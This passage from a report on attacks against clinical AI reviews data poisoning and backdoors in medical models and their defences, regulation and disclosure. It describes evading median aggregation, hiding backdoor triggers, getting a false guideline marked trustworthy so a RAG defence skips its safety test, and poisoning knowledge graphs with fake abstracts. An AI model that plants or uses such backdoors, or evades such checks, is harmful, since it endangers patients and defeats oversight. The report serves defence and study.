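In federated learning, the server usually averages the hospitals' updates, so one extreme value can shift the result a long way. A robust aggregation rule limits that influence, most simply by taking the median, or middle value, for each parameter.

Suppose five hospitals send updates for one parameter, and four of them report 0.8, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1. The result depends on the fifth:

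| Fifth hospital reports | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 (honest) | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| −10 (crude attack) | −1.24 | 0.9 |
| 0.8 (careful attack) | 0.92 | 0.9 |

The crude attack reverses the direction of the mean but barely moves the median, while the careful attack affects the median at least as badly as the mean. Minghong Fang and colleagues showed in 2020 that attackers who design their updates for the specific aggregation rule can still do considerable damage.

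The median works best against a backdoor whose trigger has its own weight. In the simple mammogram model, the attacker's mark never appears in honest hospitals' data, so their updates to its weight are all zero. The median is therefore zero, and the backdoor never enters the shared model. In a deep network, the trigger shares parameters with genuine features, so honest updates to those parameters vary, and the attacker can hide some changes within that variation.

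However, the median can filter out signs of rare diseases along with rare triggers. If only five of 50 hospitals see patients with a certain tumour, the other 45 may send updates near zero for the features that identify it, and the median then discards the five hospitals' updates for those features. This is a serious drawback for precision medicine, which depends on small groups of patients. The server also has to see each hospital's update to find the median, which rules out simple encryption schemes that reveal only the sum.

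Abtahi and colleagues consider robust aggregation the primary defence for federated learning. They warn that three to five compromised member states could poison a model trained across the European Health Data Space, a planned network for health data from all 27 EU countries. Aggregating by median could in principle withstand that many, since attackers need about half the participants to control the median completely. But patients and equipment differ between countries, so a careful attacker has a wider normal range to stay within.

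### Testing a model with deliberate attacks

Goh, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle in Health Systems*, propose two stages of checks before a hospital uses a language model. In the first, the hospital's security staff verify where the training data came from. In the second, they check the model's origin and test it for backdoors, while a clinical committee evaluates its medical performance. If a model passes the first stage but fails the second, the researchers recommend rejecting it and investigating the failure as a possible attack.

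Goh and colleagues also expect complex diagnostic cases to expose poisoned models better than exam questions do, because flawed reasoning is more likely to surface there. That may be true of a model that has learned false claims, but a model with a backdoor can reason correctly until an input contains the trigger, which testers don't know. Hospitals also can't rely on further training to remove a backdoor. Goh and colleagues cite Anthropic research in which backdoors survived the usual safety training, although the simpler ones planted by Souly and colleagues weakened with further training on clean data.

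Few hospitals have staff who can carry out an attack on their own model, so Eniolade tested whether AI agents could do it. Each agent received a clinical model, patient data and written instructions, and had to write and run its own code for four tests. The first attacked the model with the fast gradient sign method. The second measured how far a patient's data had to move towards an opposite case before the model's answer changed. The other two checked whether an outsider could tell which patients were in the training data and whether the model's stated probabilities were accurate. The agent then combined the results into a score from 0 to 100.

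There were six clinical models, three for breast tissue samples and three that predicted deaths in intensive care. Each agent audited every model three times:

| Agent | Successful audits | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18 of 18 | $12 |
| GPT-4.1 | 18 of 18 | $8 |
| GPT-4o | 11 of 18 | $27 |

Claude took about 25 minutes to audit all six models, and Eniolade estimates that a manual audit would take weeks. GPT-4o, the oldest of the three, usually failed by stopping before saving its results. In one audit it got all four tests right but added up the results wrongly, reporting a score of 34.84 instead of 56.84.

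These audits can reveal serious weaknesses. The simplest breast model had an AUROC above 0.99 on clean data, but a calculated change reduced it almost to zero, so the model ranked nearly every harmless sample above the malignant ones. However, the agents' instructions outlined each attack, so the experiment shows only that agents can carry out a known test plan cheaply. It doesn't establish whether they could work out how to attack an unfamiliar model, and all three agents are now well behind the best available.

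The combined score can also be misleading, because the two tests of manipulated inputs count for only 55% of it. A model that failed the gradient test completely could still score 65 if it did perfectly on the others, which is enough for a "conditional" recommendation. Even full marks on the gradient test can be misleading. Two of the models that received them consist of decision trees, which have no gradients to calculate. The agents had to plan the attack on a simpler substitute model, and Eniolade acknowledges that this may have led them to ineffective attacks.

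The audit didn't cover poisoning or the deep networks that read most medical images. A supplier could hide a backdoor and still pass all four tests.

### Limiting what a language model can do

Once a language model is in use, the hospital has to assume that some planted text will reach the model. Goh and colleagues recommend four layers of protection. The software checks who is making a request, screens the text for known attack patterns, and blocks any action outside the model's permitted tasks. A clinician then approves actions with serious consequences. For example, a discharge assistant could draft a change to Judith's medication, but a doctor would have to approve it before the assistant updated her drug list. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* also recommends that hospitals isolate retrieved documents and check where they came from.

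Pattern screening takes few resources but is easy to evade, since an attacker can reword an instruction. Limits on the model's permissions are more dependable because they still hold after an attack has changed the model's behavior, so an assistant without permission to order drugs can't order the wrong one. These limits also make the assistant less useful and create more work for clinicians, who may start approving requests without reading them. A false BRCA1 result could still pass through all four layers.

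Developers can also restrict the form of a model's answers. Abtahi and colleagues give the example of Dynasmile, a program for orthodontists that converts a video of a smile into 13 points on the face and eight measurements. If a poisoned version placed a point in an anatomically impossible position, a simple rule would catch it. To avoid detection, an attacker would have to keep every measurement plausible, which limits the size of the error.

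### Comparing several answers

Like adversarial training, defences against planted documents can reduce accuracy, as Zhang and colleagues found with Astute RAG. They tried to avoid this with a program that chooses a method for each question. It collects five answers, including the model's own answer without the retrieved document, one based on the document and one checked by a second model. The second model also assesses whether the document seems reliable. The program keeps the model's own answer unless another seems clearly better.

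Across seven sets of questions, some poisoned and some clean, the program averaged 78.9% accuracy and scored 69.2% on its worst set. The best competing method averaged 78.0% but scored only 54.6% on its worst set. The difference in averages could be due to chance, but the improvement on the worst set is clear. These results are good evidence that a defence can adapt to each question and lose little accuracy overall, though it has to run the model several times per question.

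It also gives an attacker a new target. When the second model marks a document as trustworthy, the program chooses an answer based on that document and skips its usual safety test. An attacker could therefore avoid the test by writing a false guideline that the second model marks as trustworthy.

Abtahi's team proposed MEDLEY, a scheme that shows clinicians where models disagree instead of choosing one answer. They reason that someone who poisons one supplier's model will probably not have poisoned the others, so the corrupted model will start to disagree with them or with its own earlier versions. Staff would first measure how often the models normally disagree, then look for unusual changes, especially within one group of patients.

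Abtahi and colleagues acknowledge that MEDLEY is unvalidated, and they list its computing requirements, number of alerts and rate of false alarms as open questions. *Leveraging Imperfection with MEDLEY* (Abtahi, Astaraki and Seoane, 2025) reports the only demonstration so far, which ran more than 30 language models on invented cases and did not test any attack. Across 12 cases, the share of models that agreed on the diagnosis ranged from 48% to 95%. Ordinary uncertainty can therefore cause a great deal of disagreement.

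Detection could be slow. As a rough example, suppose 1,000 women from a targeted group attend screening each month, and two models normally disagree about 4% of them, or 40 women. Six of the 1,000 have cancer, and a poisoned model begins to miss half of these. That adds three disagreements a month, while chance alone typically moves the total by about six. The extra disagreements would take around 17 months to reach twice the chance variation. Comparing the models only on confirmed cancers would give a clearer signal, but the hospital would have to wait until the missed cancers were discovered.

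Comparing models fails when they all share a weakness, for instance because their suppliers started from the same foundation model. It also does not help against a false gene result in Judith's record, since every model would read the same record.

### Checking answers against medical facts

In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber and colleagues checked answers against a knowledge graph, a database that stores each medical fact as a link between two items, such as a drug and a disease. Their program compared the medical relationships in each passage with those in the graph and flagged passages that did not match.

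The check caught 91.9% of harmful passages. Its F1 score, which combines this sensitivity with precision, the share of flags that are correct, was 85.7%. The precision follows from the two figures:

precision = (F1 × sensitivity) / (2 × sensitivity − F1) = (0.857 × 0.919) / (1.838 − 0.857) ≈ 80%

About one flag in five was therefore a false alarm, and about one harmful passage in 12 went undetected. Because the check does not depend on the language model, it works even if nobody knows how or when someone poisoned the model. But it can only test the kinds of relationships the graph contains. If a new drug is missing from the graph, true statements about that drug could trigger false alarms. The check also can't detect a false statement about Judith's own test result, because that result isn't general medical knowledge.

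An informed attacker could poison the graph as well. In *Poisoning medical knowledge using large language models* (2024), Yang, Xu and colleagues built a graph from 3.8 million papers and used it to rank drugs by their apparent relevance to a disease. Adding a single false abstract written by a language model raised the drug from the top 1,000 to the top ten for 71.3% of the drug and disease pairs they tested. Rare and new drugs were the easiest to promote. When GPT-4 screened the abstracts, 78.2% of the false ones passed even a strict setting.

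They tested the attack on drug rankings, not on a check like Alber's. But a false link that raises a drug's ranking could also make a false statement about that drug match the graph. Larger and more varied graphs resisted the attack better, and a graph built from peer-reviewed papers resisted it better than one built from preprints. Strict filtering of suspicious links also helped, though it can remove genuine discoveries that only one paper has reported.

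### When nearly every alarm is false

Detection software has the same problem as radiologists who look for forged scans: when attacks are rare, most alarms are false. Suppose a detector catches 95% of altered scans and wrongly flags 1% of genuine ones, and that one scan in 10,000 is altered. Among a million scans:

| | Altered | Genuine |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 100 | 999,900 |
| Flagged | 95 | 9,999 |

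Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms, about 1%, are correct. For half of alarms to be correct, the detector could wrongly flag at most about one in 10,500 genuine scans.

The figures for the knowledge-graph check depend on the share of harmful passages in the same way. If half the passages in the test were harmful, a precision of 80% means the check flagged about 23% of the harmless ones. In a hospital where 1% of answers were harmful, about 4% of the check's alarms would be correct.

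A second detector helps if its mistakes are independent of the first one's. With the same error rates, it would also flag 90 of the 95 altered scans and about 100 of the 9,999 genuine ones, so nearly half of the remaining alarms would be correct. The real improvement would be smaller, because two detectors trained on similar images tend to make the same mistakes. Hospitals and insurers can also use detectors where forgery is more common. If 1% of the images submitted with a certain type of insurance claim were false, about half of the first detector's alarms would be correct, even without a second detector.

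The workload that false alarms create depends on how flagged scans are checked. A radiologist who spent five minutes on each of 9,999 false alarms would need more than 800 hours. If the scanner had digitally signed its images, software could compare each flagged scan with the signed original in seconds, and the radiologist would see only those that did not match.

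## Legal duties, disclosure and rebuilding trust

Some of these defences are already legal duties in the United States and the European Union, but most rules that name data poisoning are drafts or have yet to take effect.

### What the FDA requires and what it recommends

Since March 2023, U.S. law (section 524B) has required anyone applying to market a "cyber device" to submit a cybersecurity plan. A cyber device is one that contains software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. The maker must look for vulnerabilities after the product goes on sale, issue updates, fix critical flaws as soon as possible and give the FDA a list of the software components. The law does not mention AI or training data. The list would show which open-source library a mammogram model uses, but not whether the supplier trained the model on an altered dataset.

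| FDA rule or document | Status in December 2026 | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Section 524B | Binding | Security plans, updates, list of software components |
| Quality system rule | Binding, revised version in force since 2 February 2026 | Risk management throughout a device's life |
| Reporting rules | Binding | Deaths, serious injuries, malfunctions, corrections |
| Cybersecurity guidance | Final since 3 February 2026, not binding | How to analyse threats, design and test for security |
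| Guidance on AI devices | Draft from January 2025, not binding | Data poisoning, altered inputs, monitoring |
| Generative AI devices | Discussion paper from August 2026 | Questions for public comment |

FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026) explains that "should" in the agency's guidance means a recommendation, and that device makers may meet the law in other ways.

The FDA's draft on AI devices deals with manipulated data most directly. The FDA suggests that makers guard against poisoning by authenticating their data, searching it for anomalies and using checksums. It also suggests adversarial training to protect against altered inputs, with any loss of accuracy reported. The minimum security tests in the draft are penetration testing, in which hired experts try to break into the system, and fuzz testing, in which a program sends it malformed inputs. Neither is likely to reveal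 a backdoor, because an image with a trigger is a well-formed file and an attacker can use the backdoor without breaking into the system.

Other parts of the draft might help more, although the FDA did not write them with attackers in mind. The draft recommends testing on data from separate clinical sites and reporting accuracy by sex, age, ethnicity and type of equipment, which would make poisoning aimed at one group of patients easier to detect. But the FDA generally does not require a monitoring plan for products that resemble one already on sale, and most AI devices reach the market on that basis.

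Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that the FDA has made finalising its 2025 draft a priority for the fiscal year ending in September 2027. The agency also plans a draft on generative AI, and in August it opened a discussion paper on the subject for comment (FDA, 2026). Abtahi and colleagues complain that the agency concentrates on drift and neglects deliberate attacks. This criticism is fair to the binding rules but less fair to the 2025 draft.

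### Europe's postponed duties

EU law on medical devices and laboratory tests requires makers to follow the state of the art in information security and to specify how users should protect a product against unauthorised access. An AI model that reads mammograms normally also needs an outside assessment before it can be sold. However, the device regulations don't mention data poisoning.

Article 15 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, will require makers of high-risk systems to take appropriate measures to prevent, detect and respond to poisoned training data, tampered pre-trained components and inputs designed to cause mistakes. Abtahi and colleagues object that the Act does not specifically require adversarial testing. Article 15 prescribes no particular test, but a maker could hardly demonstrate resilience without testing. A more serious doubt is whether the article covers insiders.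 Its general duty is to resist "unauthorised third parties", and a technician whose job is to add images is authorised and may not count as a third party.

For AI in medical devices, these duties were due to start in August 2027. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 moved the date to 2 August 2028, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) cites late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities as reasons for the delay. Products already on sale when the duties begin will generally be exempt unless their design changes significantly.

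Article 15 may never apply to medical devices in full. The amended text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* lets the Commission limit the article where product law gives equal or better protection, and sets a deadline of 2 August 2027 for adopting the necessary acts. The European Commission (2025) has also proposed moving medical devices from Section A to Section B of the list that connects device law to the AI Act, as LexisNexis' *European Commission seeks to ease AI Act burden* (2025) explains. The high-risk duties don't apply directly to products in Section B, so the EU has to write equivalents into the law on each product.

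RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the European Parliament's health committee largely kept the Commission's proposal. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported on 25 November that Parliament would vote in December, and member states must also agree. In *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026), the TÜV-Verband, an association of German testing companies, warns against taking medical devices out of the AI Act. Its members earn money from such testing, but the concern is reasonable, because device law would need its own rule on poisoning to replace the Act's Article 15.

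### Clinical AI outside device law

Whether software counts as a medical device depends largely on what its maker intends it to do. Several systems that could affect Judith's care may therefore fall outside the rules:

| System | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Mammogram model | Device | Device |
| BRCA1 test | Often under laboratory rules instead, if the laboratory designed the test itself | Device, with an exemption for some tests that hospitals make and use themselves |
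| Model that drafts her treatment plan | Can be exempt if it works from written reports and her oncologist can check the reasons for its advice | Device if intended to guide her treatment |
| Software that only writes up consultations | Usually not a device | Usually not a device |
| General chatbot she consults at home | Usually not a device unless promoted for medical use | Usually not a device unless intended for medical use |

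The US FDA had planned to phase in device rules for tests that laboratories design themselves, including genetic tests, but a federal court in Texas struck down the plan in March 2025.

The exemption for treatment advice assumes that a doctor who can see the reasons will catch a mistake. The experiments on persuasive AI suggest otherwise, and a false gene result would make the reasons for the wrong plan look sound to the oncologist. A general chatbot can give the same advice with less oversight. Its maker may have duties under consumer law or the EU's rules for general-purpose models, but doesn't have to prove that the chatbot is safe for choosing a cancer drug.

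### Does privacy law hinder detection?

Abtahi and colleagues argue that privacy laws, mainly HIPAA in the United States and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in the EU, protect attackers by making hospitals reluctant to compare patients' records. In one of their scenarios, recruits pose as patients and report scripted symptoms, which a hospital could detect only by comparing records. The hospital might need evidence of a plot to justify that comparison, but it would have no other way to get the evidence.

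Abtahi and colleagues concede that both laws allow this analysis if hospitals set up formal monitoring, document why they need it and avoid discrimination. They call these conditions "substantive operational hurdles rather than insurmountable legal barriers", a much weaker claim than the "legal paradox" they describe a few lines earlier.

Privacy law allows a hospital to check at least its own records for manipulated data. HIPAA lets hospitals use records for quality checks without asking each patient, and comparing old scan labels with biopsy results is an ordinary check of this kind. HIPAA's security rule also requires hospitals to protect records from improper alteration and to review system logs, and the GDPR requires them to keep data accurate and secure. A search that only flags records for a person to examine makes no decision about a patient, so the GDPR's limits on automated decisions,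 which Abtahi and colleagues cite, shouldn't apply to it.

Comparisons between hospitals are harder. A US contractor may combine several hospitals' records for quality analysis, but each hospital needs a contract with it, and a cautious legal department can easily refuse. Federated learning avoids some of this work but makes an attack harder to trace.

Poisoning can look like bias, so a hospital may need to compare a model's errors across ethnic groups, which means processing especially sensitive data. The legal basis for this in Europe used to cover only makers of high-risk systems, but the July 2026 amendment extends it to the organisations that use them. The processing must be strictly necessary for finding or correcting bias, but a hospital wouldn't have to know beforehand whether an attacker had caused the bias.

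### Reporting a suspected manipulation

No single authority receives every report. The duties depend on whether a device may have harmed someone and whether anyone breached the security of patients' data:

| Event | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| A device may have contributed to a death or serious injury | The maker tells the FDA within 30 days, or five working days if urgent action is needed. The hospital reports deaths to the FDA and the maker, and serious injuries to the maker, within ten working days. | The maker tells the national authority within 15 days, ten for a death and two for a serious threat to public health. |
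| The maker corrects or withdraws a device to reduce a health risk | It tells the FDA within ten working days. | It tells the authority beforehand, unless the case is urgent, and warns users. |
| A breach affects patients' data | The hospital tells patients within 60 days and also notifies the health department. | The hospital tells the data protection authority within 72 hours, and patients without undue delay if the risk to them is high. |

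*The time limits are maximums. Exceptions apply, for example where a data breach poses little risk.*

Under the GDPR, unlawfully altering personal data is a breach even if nobody leaks it, so falsifying a patient's gene result would count. HIPAA defines a breach as improper access, use or disclosure, which would usually cover the same act. Adding computer-generated mammograms to a training set, however, might not breach any patient's privacy. If it didn't, the hospital would have no duty under these laws to notify patients, even though the poisoned model could harm many of them.

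The rules for reporting device problems also have gaps. A US hospital that discovers a backdoor before anyone is seriously hurt can report it to the FDA but doesn't have to. If someone forged a scan in the hospital's archive, the maker of the AI that read it could reasonably conclude there was no malfunction to report. A hospital that suspects manipulation should therefore tell the maker early, since other hospitals may be using the same model and only the maker knows which ones.

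### Finding the affected patients

Device law deals mainly with correcting products. No statute in either jurisdiction appears to set out how a hospital must trace patients whose care has involved manipulated data, but the hospital's general duty of care requires it to act on a known danger.

Before anyone repairs the system, staff need to preserve the logs, the images and the exact version of the model, because a routine update could destroy the evidence. They then have to work out when the manipulation began and which patients' data passed through the affected point. How they recheck those patients depends on what the attacker changed:

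| What was altered | Who may be affected | A reliable recheck |
|---|---|---|
| Scans, by a perturbation | Everyone scanned while the attacker had access | A radiologist rereads the scan without the AI result |
| Scans, by forgery | The same patients | Comparison with an untouched original, or a new scan |
| A model's training data | Everyone assessed by a version trained on that data | A reading that does not use the model |
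| A gene result | The patient, and relatives who relied on the result | A new sample, tested by another laboratory |
| Notes or planted instructions | Patients whose records or plans used the text | Comparison with the original reports |

Rereading a forged mammogram would repeat the error because the image itself is wrong. Suppose an attacker could alter images for 60 days, during which the hospital took 6,000 mammograms. If the scanner had digitally signed each image, software could quickly identify the altered ones. Without signatures or clean backups, all 6,000 women might need a new mammogram, which would take 150 days on one machine that handles 40 women a day. The hospital would have to start with the women at highest risk, such as those with symptoms or a harmful BRCA1 variant, provided that it could trust its records of those variants.

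The corrected result also has to replace every copy of the false one. Judith's family doctor may have a copy, her sister may have decided against a test because of the false result, and a supplier may have collected it for retraining.

### Who pays for the harm?

The attacker is responsible but may be impossible to identify or unable to pay, so an injured patient would probably sue the AI system's maker, the hospital or the doctor. There seems to be no reported court decision on a manipulated clinical AI system, and the outcome of a lawsuit would depend on where the patient lives.

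A maker is most exposed to liability if it ignored a known vulnerability or never checked where its training data came from. European patients will soon have a stronger claim under a new Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. The directive treats software as a product, and patients who show that a defect caused their injury don't have to prove negligence. Courts can consider weak cybersecurity when deciding whether a product is defective, and a maker can't reduce what it owes merely because a hacker also contributed to the harm. Judges can order companies to disclose evidence and, in technically complex cases, presume a defect. These powers matter in backdoor cases because the supplier holds nearly all the evidence. In the United States, the rules vary by state, and federal law blocks many claims over devices that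 passed the FDA's strictest form of review.

A hospital could be liable for shared passwords, missed updates or continuing to use a system after a warning. It may also be liable for an employee who altered data, though courts differ on whether employers are responsible for deliberate wrongdoing by staff. Doctors are usually judged against what a reasonably careful colleague would have done. Few colleagues would have spotted a well-forged scan, so the radiologist who misread it has a good defence. A doctor who sent Judith home because the AI score was low, despite the lump she could feel, would have a much weaker one.

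A patient generally also has to show that correct data would have led to a better outcome. If the hospital kept no record of the model's version or original inputs, the patient may be unable to prove this, and the hospital may be unable to prove that someone else was at fault.

### Telling patients and regaining their trust

Research on what patients want to hear after a medical error is fairly consistent. In 2003, Thomas Gallagher and colleagues reported on focus groups with 52 patients, who wanted to know what had happened, why, how it would affect their health and how the hospital would prevent a repeat. They also wanted an apology. Doctors in the study agreed they should disclose harmful errors but often chose their words carefully and avoided calling the event an error.

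Hospitals often fear that disclosing errors will bring lawsuits. The University of Michigan's health system began telling patients about errors and offering compensation where it was at fault. Allen Kachalia and colleagues reported in 2010 that new claims then fell from 7.03 to 4.52 a month per 100,000 patient visits and other encounters, and lawsuits from 2.13 to 0.75. The study had no comparison group, so claims may have been falling for other reasons, but there is no sign in the figures that disclosure led to more claims or lawsuits. An apology alone may not have the same effect. In 2019, Benjamin McMichael and colleagues found that US state laws that keep doctors' apologies out of court did not reduce malpractice risk overall.

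Manipulation is harder to disclose than an ordinary error because a hospital with a suspect model may need months to learn what happened and which patients were affected. A surgeon who operates on the wrong knee knows both at once. If the hospital waits, patients go without treatment, but an early announcement may be wrong. In May 2018, for example, the British government announced that a computer error had left about 450,000 women in England without a final invitation to breast screening. The true number was far lower, and an independent review traced much of the problem to confusion over the age at which invitations should stop. A hospital can reduce the risk of misleading patients by telling them which facts it has confirmed, which it is still checking and when it will contact them again.

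A hospital must also decide what to apologise for. In a 2004 study, Peter Kim and colleagues showed people a job interview in which the applicant was accused of wrongdoing in a previous job. An apology restored more trust than a denial when the accusation was incompetence, but a denial worked better when the accusation was dishonesty, unless evidence of guilt came out later. Patients might see an outside attack as a failure of competence and an attack by an employee as a failure of integrity. Even in the second case, a hospital can't safely rely on a denial, because an investigation may soon contradict it. It can apologise for weak security without taking the blame for the attacker's intent.

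Experiments with machines are less encouraging. Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert (2023) had people work with a simulated warehouse robot that made three mistakes and, after each one, apologised, explained itself, denied the mistake or promised to do better. None of these responses fully restored trust. Picking the wrong box is much less serious than missing a cancer, and the robot spoke for itself, while a patient would hear from her doctor. But the experiment suggests that a hospital can't expect a well-worded message to make up for repeated failures.

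After an attack, an apology that wins back patients' trust puts them in danger again if the backdoor is still in the model. The hospital should aim for calibrated trust, which requires evidence that the system has become safer. Correcting the model and having it independently audited can provide that evidence, though there is little research on whether patients would find an audit convincing. The auditor should have no stake in the product and should publish which data and model versions it examined, how accurate the model was for each group of patients, and what it could not test. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* recommends extra scrutiny for any model whose training outsiders can't audit, and initial use only for clearly bounded tasks. The same precautions would suit a model that returns to service after an attack. Even a careful auditor can't rule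 out a backdoor with an unknown trigger, so the hospital should not tell patients that the system is now secure. It can tell them what it has replaced, who checked the replacement, and which of their results another laboratory has confirmed.
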